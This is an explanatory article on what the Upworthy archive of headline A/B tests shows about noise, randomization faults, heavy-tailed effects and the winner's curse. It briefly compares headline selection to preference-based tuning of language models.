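# What thousands of randomized headline experiments reveal about optimizing language against human reactions

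## What is a headline experiment, and what records of them exist?

In a headline experiment, a publisher writes several headlines for one story, shows each to a randomly chosen share of its readers and counts the clicks. This is a kind of A/B test, an experiment that shows randomly assigned people different versions of something and compares their reactions. Each version is called an arm. Because readers are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in every respect except the headline they see. If one arm then draws more clicks than chance can explain, the cause is the wording or something else that differs between the arms.

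Technology companies and political campaigns ran tests like this before news publishers did. The New York Times has its own testing platform (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng 2024, *LOLA*), and researchers have studied headline tests from the Washington Post. Most companies keep their results private. The main exception is Upworthy, a US site that started in 2012 to win a huge audience for "stuff that matters" and was very successful for a while. Its owners later gave the testing records to a group of academics, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released them as an open dataset of 32,487 tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. No other public record shows on this scale what happens when people select language by measured human reactions, which is also roughly how developers tune chatbots.

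### One test, from drafts to clicks

Upworthy's writers mostly looked for material already online that they thought could be more popular with better promotion, rather than reporting stories themselves. They wrote a new page around the material and then worked on the headline. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story, according to Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Nieman Lab printed one such list for a video about immigration law, with entries like "Can You Spot The Celebrity Immigrant?". The editors then picked the few drafts they found most promising and combined each with an image and sometimes a line of descriptive text. Upworthy called each combination a package, and each package was one arm of the test. Editors seldom tried every possible combination, so a test with four headlines and two images might have four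 arms instead of eight.

One test was about gas fracking in New York. Ye and colleagues report its click and impression counts, and the rates and standard errors below are calculated from those counts.

| Headline | Click-through rate | Standard error | Clicks | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 0.56% | 0.14 points | 15 | 2,675 |
| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 0.72% | 0.16 points | 19 | 2,639 |
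| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And … | 1.24% | 0.21 points | 34 | 2,734 |

When a browser requested a page from Upworthy's site, the software picked one of the arms at random and built it into the page as a link to the story. The site ran only one test at a time. An impression is one placement of an arm on an assigned reader's page. The reader may not have seen it, because the link sometimes sat at the bottom of the page, where many people never scrolled. Matias and colleagues therefore class all the tests as intent-to-treat studies, which measure the effect of offering people a headline whether or not they looked at it. Readers who didn't look lower every arm's click rate, but random assignment spreads them evenly across the arms, so the comparison stays fair.

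The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. For the Yoko Ono headline that is 34 / 2,734, or 1.24%. Another 2,734 readers would not have produced exactly 34 clicks again, and the standard error says how far off a measured rate typically is for that reason alone. For a click-through rate *p* measured on *n* impressions it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for this headline gives 0.21 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two arms is larger, since both rates are noisy: one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root. The Yoko Ono headline beat the water-supply headline by 0.68 points with a standard error of 0.26, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors, which chance seldom produces. The "Un-Fracked" headline beat the water-supply headline by 0.16 points with a standard error of 0.22. That second gap is four clicks,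 and it could easily be nothing.

### How editors stopped a test and picked a version

Editors could watch a running test in an internal system called the Farm, where a dashboard showed the impressions and clicks for each arm. Tests had no fixed end point, so an editor stopped one when they felt it had enough data, then either chose a package for the whole site or wrote new packages and started again. Editors sometimes chose a package other than the top scorer. The archive's "winner" column records the editor's choice, so a researcher who wants the best-performing headline has to work it out from the clicks.

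It is a little uncertain how closely the staff looked at the numbers. Daniel Mintz, who ran data analysis at Upworthy, said in a talk at Columbia Journalism School that the company often hid raw figures from its curators because the figures distracted them, and showed labels such as "bestish" instead. The Global Investigative Journalism Network summarized the talk in *for measuring impact of journalism and advocacy data is not just data*. Mintz may have been referring to figures on how well posts did after publication, or to a different period from the one that Matias and colleagues reconstructed through interviews with seven current and former employees.

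Stopping a test by judgment raises the risk of a false winner. The gap between two arms fluctuates as readers arrive, so someone who checks it repeatedly has many chances to catch it at a high point. If an editor compares two equally good headlines ten times at even intervals and stops at the first gap that passes the usual 5% significance threshold, the test will produce a false winner about 19% of the time. Upworthy's editors followed no such explicit rule, so nobody can compute the actual rate for their tests, but the problem is the same. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, points out that ordinary p-values assume a sample size fixed in advance and may not be valid for these tests. Follow-up tests also reuse content from earlier ones but appear in the archive as separate tests, so the 32,487 tests are not all independent.

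The dashboard also gave editors a figure called "significance", a name that has misled people or easily could. For each web page that hosted the test, the software compared a package's click-through rate with the combined rate of all packages from earlier tests on that page, then merged these comparisons into one number. The figure therefore did not show whether a package beat the others in the same test, and a package could presumably score well while losing to one of them. The engineers also kept changing the formula, so the column's meaning differs from year to year.

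The tests also lacked two things a scientist would expect. Upworthy made no power calculation, which estimates beforehand how many readers a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. It also had no control group, because editors did not include a plain or standard headline as a baseline. Every arm was an attempt at a hit, so the tests can show that one attempt beat another but not how much any of them gained over an ordinary headline.

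The lack of a baseline also affects research, because the analyst must decide which arms to compare. Aubin Le Quere and Matias give an example in their teaching slides, *Asking Questions with the Upworthy Archive*. One test had four headlines about a British party that had tried to appeal to women voters with a pink bus. Two named the comedian John Oliver and two did not. Naming Oliver changed the click-through rate by 0.07 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on which pair the analyst compares.

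### What the archive contains

The archive covers tests from January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015. Its 32,487 tests include 150,817 packages, which drew 538,272,878 impressions and 8,182,674 clicks, for an overall click-through rate of 1.52%. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median test had 4 packages, 14,342 impressions and 201 clicks. A companion file holds 78,232 packages that never took part in a real test, many of them drafts that writers never submitted or editors rejected. Upworthy's current editors write that they no longer test headlines, so the archive will not grow.

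Anyone who tries enough ideas on this much data will find a pattern that is only luck. Matias and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the tests at random into three portions, each with the same mix of weeks. They first released an exploratory portion of 4,873 tests. Researchers could look for patterns there, write down their hypotheses and method, and submit the plan to a journal. They received the confirmatory portion of 22,743 tests only after the journal had accepted the plan. The team kept back a hold-out portion of 4,871 tests for a study of how scientists use such data. All three have been public since August 2021. Robertson and colleagues followed this procedure, as did Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. This is a good reason to trust their findings more than those of someone who searched the full file freely.

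Studies that use the archive also keep far fewer than its 32,487 tests. Many tests varied the image, and the archive has no images, only an ID that shows whether two packages shared one. Ye and colleagues kept 17,681 tests after removing those that tested images. Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743 tests and kept 12,448 after applying their own filters. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) starts from 3,603 paired tests, of which only 417 compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not.

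The archive also records only totals per arm, not individual readers, so nobody can find out whether a headline that won overall put off some group. Researchers also can't safely compare click rates across tests. Many readers came through links on social media, and Upworthy's staff believed that a widely shared article about a celebrity could fill a day's tests with that celebrity's admirers. A rate of 2% on Monday and 1% on Tuesday may therefore reflect different groups of readers. This doesn't affect comparisons within a test if all the arms drew readers from the same group, but for part of the archive they probably didn't.

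### The randomization fault

If 8,048 readers are each equally likely to be assigned to any of three groups, as in the fracking test, each group should have about 2,683 readers, give or take about 42. The actual counts differ from that by 8, 44 and 51, which is normal for random assignment. About two years after the archive came out, the researchers Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson alerted its creators to tests with much more unequal groups. Statisticians call such a large imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. It is a standard warning, though not proof, that assignment was faulty.

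Matias describes what happened next in a post on the archive's website. Before publication, the team had interviewed engineers, read the code that assigned readers and run simulations of it, and had found no problems. When they now plotted the suspicious tests over time, they saw that the trouble began in June 2013 and ended in January 2014. The engineers remembered no change that would account for it, but they suggested the web cache, an outside service called Cloudflare that stored copies of pages and served them to visitors when traffic was heavy. The cache probably stored a page with one arm in it and served that arm to everybody until the copy expired, then did the same with the next arm. Upworthy's own code was randomizing correctly, so nobody had found the fault by reading it.

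Such a cache shows one headline for a while, then shows the other to the readers who come next. If a celebrity story took off in between, the two headlines would reach different audiences, and the test would partly measure that difference. The imbalance varied with the hour at which Upworthy published a test, which fits this explanation. But the cache's settings from that period are not available, so the cause remains a well-supported guess.

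In a December 2024 correction to the data paper, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, may have been affected. They advise researchers to treat every test from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014 as not randomized and to leave it out of any analysis of cause and effect. The corrected data file has a column that flags these tests. Older copies lack this column, so Maiorano, who used one, had to identify the tests by date.

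Matias reports that the team alerted seven groups that had published causal research using the archive, and that all seven reran their analyses without the doubtful tests and found no material change. The Upworthy Research Archive's documentation mentions six studies. Gligorić and colleagues, who had studied 24,333 pairs of headlines, got nearly identical results the second time, as did Robertson and colleagues for their finding on negative words.

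That is reassuring about averages over thousands of tests, but less so about anything smaller. Matias remarks that a finding based on more than 25,000 tests would be hard to overturn with a few thousand more. Maiorano's study used only 190 tests, 42 of them from the faulty period, to compare two ways of having a language model rank headlines. Without those 42 tests, the better method's advantage in rank correlation fell from 0.222 to 0.157 for one of the two models. Its 95% interval went from 0.061 to 0.385 to −0.030 to 0.346, which includes zero. Part of that change is due to having less data, which tends to widen an interval. But a conclusion that depends on a few dozen Upworthy tests, or on one striking example, needs a check of the test dates.

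### What a click stands in for

The archive records nothing that happened after the click, such as whether readers finished the story, shared it, felt cheated by it or came back the next day. Upworthy kept daily site-wide figures such as the average length of a visit, but one cannot trace them to a headline. Yet the company's stated aim depended on what readers did after clicking. Mintz described it as "drawing massive attention to the things that really matter", and added that "with clicks you can just keep clicking". The click-through rate, which Upworthy measured and selected for, was a proxy for its target, attention to things that matter. A proxy is useful as long as it rises with the target, and one cannot tell from the tests alone when it stops doing so.

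Developers tune language models on human reactions in much the same way that editors test headlines. The model writes two or more candidate answers to one request. People choose the one they like better, rate each one, or react in a live product with a thumbs-up or a click, and the developer records which text they favoured. Two texts with such a record are called a preference pair. Training then makes the favoured text and others like it more probable, and the rejected text and others like it less probable. Many developers also train a second model, called a reward model, on the recorded reactions to predict how people would score a new text, and use its scores for further training. The immediate reaction is the proxy, and the target is an answer that is true and serves the person who asked. When an Upworthy editor mistook a lucky headline for a good one, the mistake affected one story,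 but a tuned model carries what it learned from a lucky or misleading reaction into its answers to other people's requests.

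## How large are the real differences between headlines for the same story?

How often an editor mistook a lucky headline for a good one depends on how far apart the headlines really were. The archive does not record that. It records measured click-through rates, and these would differ even if every headline in a test were equally good. The quantity of interest is the true effect, the difference between two arms that an unlimited number of readers would show. Across a large set of comparisons, true effects and noise both make the measured differences vary, and their contributions add up:

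$$\text{variance of measured differences} = \text{variance of true effects} + \text{average } SE^2$$

Here SE is the standard error of a difference, calculated from clicks and impressions. Subtracting the noise from the observed spread leaves the real spread.

### The noise in an average test

The average arm had 3,569 impressions and about 54 clicks, a rate of 1.52%. The standard error is 0.20 percentage points, so the measured rate is typically off by about 14% of its value. When click rates are low, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of clicks. An arm with 15 clicks is therefore typically off by 26%, and one with 100 clicks by 10%. Reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 clicks.

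The difference between two average arms has a standard error of 0.29 points. Four equally good headlines in such a test would show an average gap of about 0.42 points between the highest and lowest results, and the dashboard would still rank them.

Published figures on headline testing usually give measured gaps, which include random noise. Poynter (2015), the US journalism institute, reported on about 10,000 tests that the analytics company Chartbeat ran for publishers. In tests of two headlines, the winner did about 25% better. Two identical headlines in a test of Upworthy's average size would produce a "winner" about 16% better than the other, so a good part of a 25% lead can be luck. When publishers tested six variants, the winner did 2.6 times as well as the average variant. Luck alone would give about 1.17 times in tests of Upworthy's size, so either some of those headlines really were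 much better or the tests were much smaller.

How large must a true effect be before a test of average size can detect it reliably? The usual standard is 80% power, an 80% chance that the measured gap passes the 5% significance threshold. The gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher for 80% of measurements to land above that line:

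$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.29 = 0.81 \text{ points}$$

That is roughly half the base rate. One headline would need a true rate of about 1.1% and the other about 1.9%.

Upworthy's tests were too small to reliably detect smaller improvements, because halving the gap quadruples the number of readers a test needs. Detecting a 10% improvement with the same power would have taken about 100,000 impressions per arm, 28 times the average. Upworthy did not have enough readers for that. According to Ye and colleagues, tests used 22.9% of the site's traffic. If Upworthy had spent all of its traffic on the same tests, the smallest detectable improvement would still have been about 25%.

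### A doubtful winner and a clear one

The fracking test shows what this means for a single story. The Yoko Ono headline clearly beat the water-supply headline, but the best headline also has to beat the runner-up. Yoko Ono drew 34 clicks and the "Un-Fracked" headline 19. The gap between those two, divided by its standard error, is

$$\frac{1.244 - 0.720}{\sqrt{0.212^2 + 0.165^2}} = \frac{0.524}{0.269} = 1.95$$

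which falls just short of 1.96. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about zero to 1.05 points, so the Yoko Ono headline may be more than twice as good as the runner-up or no better at all. Even 1.95 is flattering, since the headline got into this comparison by coming top of three. Three equally good headlines would produce click counts this uneven less than 2% of the time, so the three probably do differ. It is the identity of the best one that remains doubtful.

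Ye and colleagues print a second test, for a story about homosexuality. A headline that began "If You Know Anyone Who Is Afraid Of Gay People, Here's A Cartoon" drew 120 clicks on 4,155 impressions. The alternative, "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay", drew 41 on 4,080. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{2.888 - 1.005}{\sqrt{0.260^2 + 0.156^2}} = \frac{1.883}{0.303} = 6.2$$

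If the two headlines were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion tests. The true gap is probably between 1.3 and 2.5 points, which makes the cartoon headline two to four times as likely to be clicked. The impression counts are as close to equal as random assignment should make them, so this test shows no sign of the caching fault.

The cartoon test has a clear winner mainly because its headlines' click rates differed so much. It also had about 50% more readers per arm, but that explains little. With that many readers and the same click rates, the fracking result would have risen only from 1.95 to about 2.4.

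### How many differences stand out from the noise

Ye and colleagues counted 39,158 pairs of headlines whose click rates differed at the 5% significance level. Judging by the number of headlines per test, their 17,681 headline tests contain about 144,000 pairs, so about 27% of pairs differed at that level. If the headlines in each test were equally good, about 5% of pairs, or 7,200, would still differ that much by chance. Most of the 39,158 differences are therefore real, although the count includes tests from the months of faulty randomization, and editors may have added some false differences by using their own judgment to decide when to stop tests.

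If true effects followed a normal curve, that 27% would imply that their standard deviation is about 1.5 times the standard error of a measured difference, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. That is about 30% of the typical click rate in these headline tests. So headline wording matters a good deal, but in most pairs the effect is too small for one test to confirm.

Fewer tests have a clear winner than have a clear difference between some two headlines, because a winner must beat the runner-up, not just a weaker headline. With true rates spread as above, the top headline in a four-headline test would lead the runner-up by 1.96 standard errors in only about one test in ten. This estimate is rough, and it assumes a normal curve, which turns out not to fit.

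### Most differences are small and a few are very large

*Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2023) gives the most direct estimate of the shape of the distribution of true effects. Coey and Hung, who work at Meta, used the archive to test empirical Bayes, a method that estimates this distribution from a whole collection of experiments and then uses it to interpret each one.

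They discarded every package with fewer than 1,000 impressions or 100 clicks, because a bell curve describes the noise poorly when there are few clicks. This left 4,677 stories with at least two packages. For each story, they compared the two packages with the most impressions. Proper random assignment gives packages nearly equal impressions, so this is close to picking two at random. The results therefore describe the difference within an ordinary pair rather than the gap between the best and worst headlines.

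They then fitted three kinds of distribution for the true effects: a normal curve, a mixture of normal curves centred on zero with different widths, and a distribution that could take any shape. For each kind, they worked out what measured differences it would produce once the noise of the real tests was added, and chose the version that best matched the data. The normal curve fitted badly because it implied too few extreme differences, while the other two fitted closely.

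A normal curve doesn't fit these differences because it has only one width. A curve narrow enough to match the many pairs that hardly differ makes a result like the cartoon test practically impossible, and one wide enough for the cartoon test predicts too few near-ties. A distribution with more extreme values than a normal curve of the same spread has heavy tails, or fat tails.

To see how much this matters, suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of true differences come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and 20% from one with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table compares this mixture with a single normal curve that has the same overall standard deviation, 0.48 points. The last two rows give the best estimate of the true difference after a test with a standard error of 0.29 points.

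| | Single normal curve | Heavy-tailed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| True differences smaller than 0.2 points | 32% | 58% |
| True differences larger than 1.44 points | 0.3% | 3% |
| Best estimate when the test measured 0.4 points | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Best estimate when the test measured 2 points | 1.47 | 1.84 |

When the real differences between headlines have heavy tails, a modest lead is probably mostly luck, but a huge one is probably mostly real. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) likewise advises technology companies to discount small results heavily, even those that just reach significance, and to adjust outliers very little.

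In Coey and Hung's data, the spread of true effects was about 1.3 times the typical standard error, which implies that noise accounted for about 37% of the variance in measured differences. But a few large effects account for much of that spread, so in most comparisons noise was larger relative to the true effect than the ratio suggests.

### How far this carries over to ordinary headline tests

The 4,677 comparisons are not typical of the archive. A package with average impressions needs a click rate of 2.8%, nearly twice the overall rate, to reach 100 clicks. Popular packages have less relative noise, so a test of ordinary ones might well be less informative. But the 100-click filter also has an opposite effect. It removes a story unless two packages pass, so it drops lopsided tests. The cartoon test, as printed, would not have qualified, because its weaker headline had only 41 clicks.

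The rough ratio of 1.5 from the count of distinguishable pairs involves no such filter and is slightly higher than 1.3. So the filter does not seem to have exaggerated the differences, though the two figures rest on different assumptions and little can be concluded from the gap between them. Coey and Hung also kept tests in which the packages had different images, so some of the effects come from the images rather than the headlines. Their paper came out before the randomization fault was discovered, and tests that compared different audiences could have added some large false effects, making the tails look heavier than they are.

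Those faults probably don't fully explain the heavy tails, because experiments at other companies have heavy tails too. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found tails so heavy that the fitted distribution has no finite variance. In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Facebook and eBay. But Bing's effects are far smaller than Upworthy's. Even with 20 million users in a typical Bing experiment, the typical true effect was only about a seventh of the standard error. Bing's engineers were adjusting a mature product, while Upworthy's writers could replace every word a reader saw.

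Heavy tails also affect how a company should divide its readers among tests. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that when tails are very heavy, a company should try many ideas in small tests, because a small test is enough to find a huge success and huge successes supply most of the gain. With thinner tails, a few large tests are better. Upworthy's practice of writing 25 drafts per story and running short tests resembles the many-ideas strategy, but it is unclear whether its tails were heavy enough to justify that. Tails are heavy enough in the paper's model if the distribution's third moment, the average of the cubed effects, is infinite. A mixture of finitely many normal curves always has a finite third moment, so the good fit of Coey and Hung's mixture cannot settle the question. The model also assumes that a company can adopt every good idea it finds,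 whereas a publisher can use only one headline per story.

A true effect may also change with time. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) left out the period of faulty randomization and sorted the remaining headlines into 50 groups of similar meaning. A group's click rate typically moved by 0.22 percentage points from one month to the next, about 15% of its level. If all headlines rise and fall together, the ranking within a test changes little. But in one test from February 2014, a headline from one group beat a headline from another by 1.25 percentage points. When the team pooled other comparisons of the same two groups, the difference changed sign in March, April and October. Those monthly figures are noisy and come from different stories, so they are weak evidence that readers' tastes reversed, but they are a reason not to assume that one month's gap between styles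 is permanent.

### Why choosing is easier than estimating

This noise is less of a problem for an editor, who only has to choose a headline, which is easier than measuring how good it is. If two arms of average size differ by some true amount and the editor picks whichever scores higher, the average loss is the true gap multiplied by the chance of picking the worse headline.

| True gap | Chance of picking the worse headline | Average loss |
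|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 43% | 0.02 points |
| 0.2 points | 24% | 0.05 points |
| 0.4 points | 8% | 0.03 points |
| 0.8 points | 0.3% | 0.002 points |

Picking the worse headline is common only when the true gap is small, so little is lost. The average loss is never more than about 0.05 points, or 3% of the base rate, whatever the true gap, even though the estimate of the gap is typically off by 0.29 points.

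Coey and Hung prove a related result for choosing among many experiments. The error in the estimated distribution of true effects usually shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so running a hundred times as many makes it ten times smaller. The same increase makes the loss from choosing badly a hundred times smaller. The reason is similar to the one in the table. Only options close to the cut-off get misplaced, and swapping two such options makes little difference.

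They checked this by simulation. They treated the fitted mixture as the truth, drew true effects from it, and added noise of the size found in the real tests. They then selected the top 10% of the simulated treatments by several methods and compared each method with a decision-maker who knows the exact distribution of true effects but sees only the same noisy results. With 1,000 experiments, selection based on a fitted mixture fell short of this benchmark by as little as a ten-thousandth of a standard error per experiment. Selection based on a normal curve did worse, and ranking by raw scores did worse still. For both of these methods, the loss did not approach zero as experiments accumulated.

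Choices with a tiny loss in this simulation can still be wrong, because the benchmark decision-maker also picks bad options when the data mislead. The advantage over raw scores comes from experiments of unequal size, where a lucky result in a small test can outrank a more reliable one in a large test. Arms within one Upworthy test had nearly equal impressions. If their noise is equal too, every one of these methods ranks them in the same order as the raw click rates, so an editor who wants the most clicks can pick the top scorer. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) likewise finds that picking the top scorer is the best way to avoid a bad choice, but that its score often needs correcting before it is used as a forecast.

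Picking the wrong headline when the gap is small does matter if the result is used as a preference pair to train a model. At a true gap of 0.05 points, the recorded winner is the worse headline 43% of the time. That makes almost no difference to the editor, but if the record stores only which headline won, this near coin-flip gets the same weight as the cartoon test.

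## Why does a winning headline tend to do worse the second time?

If an editor tests the same four headlines twice on the same kind of readers, the winner of the first test will usually get a lower click rate in the second. Each measured rate is the headline's true rate plus a random error. That error is about as likely to be positive as negative for a headline picked in advance, but the winner's error is more likely to be positive because a positive error helps a headline come first. In the second test, the winner gets a new random error that is zero on average, so its measured rate tends to fall toward its true rate.

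Statisticians call this overestimate of the top scorer the winner's curse. It is a case of regression to the mean, the tendency for a less extreme measurement to follow an extreme one. Likewise, the headline that came last probably had some bad luck and will usually do better in a second test.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, each has to estimate its value, and the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) repeats figures from a review of the subject. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. The jar is better evidence, since oil companies might have good reasons to value the same field differently.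 Groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very large error. Likewise, a test with more headlines is more likely to include one whose measured performance is far off.

### How much of the lead is real

Suppose that the true click rates of headlines for one story follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ, and that the measurement errors follow another with standard deviation σ. Both are percentages of the average click rate. The two variances add up, as they do for differences between arms, and the share of the total that comes from real differences is

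$$\text{shrinkage factor} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This share is also the fraction of a measured lead that an editor should expect to be real. If the share is one half, headlines that score 20% above average are, as a group, really 10% above average. Multiplying a noisy lead by this share is called shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate toward the average. The same share applies to the winner, because once the editor knows a headline's score, learning that it also came top gives no further information about its error.

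How high the top score gets depends on the number of headlines. The highest of *n* draws from a normal curve lies on average *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, where *m*ₙ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.97 for 25. For the best-scoring of *n* headlines, this gives

$$\text{expected measured lead} = m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{expected true gain} = m_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

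If four headlines average 54 clicks each, as in the archive, the noise is 13.6% of the average click rate. Assuming a true spread of 10%, the winner should appear to beat the average headline by 1.03 × √(10² + 13.6²), or about 17%. The shrinkage factor is 10² / (10² + 13.6²), or 0.35, so the winner's real lead is about 6%.

The winner would get about 64 clicks in the first test and 58 in a second test with the same number of readers. That six-click drop is smaller than the typical random error in such a count, about eight clicks, so it often doesn't show in a single repeat. The winner would do worse in the second test in about three cases out of four and better in the rest.

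The next table changes one part of the example at a time. All leads and gains are relative to the average headline.

| Test | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four headlines, 54 clicks each, true spread 10% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Same, but all headlines equally good | 14.0% | 0% |
| Same, but true spread 20% | 24.9% | 17.0% |
| Same, but four times as many readers | 12.4% | 8.5% |
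| Two headlines, 54 clicks each | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Ten headlines, 54 clicks each | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Ten headlines sharing the readers of four | 36.5% | 6.5% |
| 25 headlines sharing the readers of four | 69.7% | 5.5% |

An editor can't tell from the lead alone which of these situations they are in. When four headlines are equally good, the winner still looks 14% better, which is hard to distinguish from the 17% in the first row. With more readers, the measured lead falls while the true gain rises, because the better headline wins more often and chance inflates its lead less.

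Testing more headlines helps if each one still gets as many readers. When the headlines must share a fixed number of readers, the benefit soon runs out. If Upworthy's editors had tested all of their usual 25 drafts on the readers of a four-headline test, the winner would have looked about 70% better than average, but its true performance would have been slightly worse than that of the four-headline winner. The 70% is a rough estimate because each headline would have received only about nine clicks, too few for a normal curve to describe the noise well.

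The assumed true spread of 10% is low for the archive as a whole. The earlier ratios of 1.3 to 1.5 between true effects and noise correspond to a true spread of about 20% and imply that 63% to 69% of a typical lead is real. But the heavy tails that Coey and Hung found mean that many tests compare headlines that hardly differ, and for those tests 10% is probably more accurate. The heavy tails also mean that the formula shrinks small leads too little and huge ones too much.

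The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on true rates being normally distributed. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulated a choice among three options whose true values were fixed and evenly spaced. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeded its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. When they were one standard error apart, the simulated decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time but still overestimated its choice by an average of 0.54 standard errors. For average Upworthy headlines, one standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so the overestimate would be about 0.11 points. The original paper gave 0.22 standard errors for this case because of a simulation error.

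### Stopping while the lead looks good

These calculations assume that the number of readers was fixed in advance. Upworthy's editors instead used their judgment to decide when to stop a test, which makes false winners more common and inflates the leads of real ones. If an editor stops a test after a headline has a lucky run, that luck stays in the final figure. The editor is more likely to let the test continue after an unlucky run, and later readers then dilute the bad luck.

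Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that this happens under very general conditions. They call a stopping rule optimistic if better results for an arm would end the test sooner. Under such a rule, the arm's measured rate is too high on average, and choosing the arm with the highest rate is a second source of upward bias. One of their examples is a test that stops at an arm's first success. For a headline with true click rate *p*, the average measured rate would be

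$$\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

If an editor stopped each test at the first click, a headline with Upworthy's overall click rate of 1.52% would have an average measured rate of 6.5%, more than four times its true rate. No sensible editor would stop that early, but the example shows that stopping in response to clicks can create a large bias even when nobody chooses between headlines.

Shin and colleagues also describe a bias in the other direction. Some testing software sends more readers to whichever arm is doing well. An arm that has bad luck early then gets few further readers, so its low score has little chance to recover, and measured rates come out too low on average. Upworthy's tests split readers evenly among the arms, so they did not have this partly offsetting bias.

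The earlier an editor stops a test, the larger the lead must also be to reach significance. Suppose an editor compares two equally good headlines and stops as soon as the gap passes the usual 5% significance threshold. With the archive's average number of readers per test, the gap must be at least 0.57 percentage points. With half as many readers it must be 0.80 points, and with a tenth as many it must be about 1.8 points, which is more than the average click rate. The false winners with the largest leads therefore tend to come from the tests that stopped earliest.

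Stopping like this is common elsewhere. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimate that about 73% of experimenters stop just when a positive effect reaches 90% confidence. They also estimate that about 75% of the effects were truly zero, and that stopping this way raised the share of false discoveries among those experiments from 33% to 40%. Upworthy's dashboard showed no valid confidence level for editors to wait for, and the archive does not record why each test ended. Its winners therefore probably carry some extra bias, but the size of that bias is unknown.

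### A 55% gain that nearly vanished

Publishers rarely release a second test of a winning headline, but a similar case involving buttons is well documented. In 2023, Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of square buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%. Their test covered 919 visits, with 32 clicks in 445 visits for square buttons and 53 clicks in 474 visits for rounded ones (p = 0.037).

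Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, found this implausible because such changes typically gain less than 1% in the tens of thousands of A/B tests they have seen. They repeated the comparison on SeaWorld Orlando's website and two Norwegian retail sites, and set the length of each test in advance.

| Test | Sample | Square | Rounded | Relative gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
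| Original study | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The three repeats together give a gain of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08, so even seven million users were not enough to rule out no gain at all. Evidoo, a company that keeps a database of A/B tests, ran two more repeats with over 160,000 users each and measured gains of 0.68% and 0.07%, neither of which was statistically significant.

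In the original study, the selection came from the significance threshold rather than from picking the best of many buttons, since a striking significant result is much easier to publish than a null one. Because the study was small, the difference between the two click rates had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so it had to exceed about 3.7 points to be significant. That meant a gain of roughly 50% over the square buttons' click rate. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true gain were 2%, a significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it about 28 times on average, and over 200 times if the true gain were 0.21%.

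The shrinkage formula would have given a good forecast before anyone ran the repeats. The noise was about 26% of the click rate. If true gains from such changes have a spread of 1%, the formula shrinks the 55% gain to about 0.1%, and with a spread of 2% it gives about 0.3%. The pooled result was between these, at 0.21%. Before the Norwegian results came out, Kohavi and colleagues asked 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests to predict the gain. The median prediction was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

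Luck explains the fall much more easily than some special property of one site. The repeats did use different sites and buttons, and the Norwegian sites counted clicks on "add to cart" where the original study counted clicks on "Contact Us", so rounding might really have helped more on the first site. The original interval, from 0.27 to 7.71 percentage points, is also so wide that the two sets of results are only borderline inconsistent, but that width is a reason to distrust the 55%. Headline tests are less extreme, because rewriting a headline changes clicks far more than rounding a button's corners.

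### Repeat tests in the Upworthy archive

The follow-up tests in Upworthy's records reuse content from earlier tests, so researchers might be able to treat them as rough repeats and measure regression to the mean directly. No published study appears to have done this.

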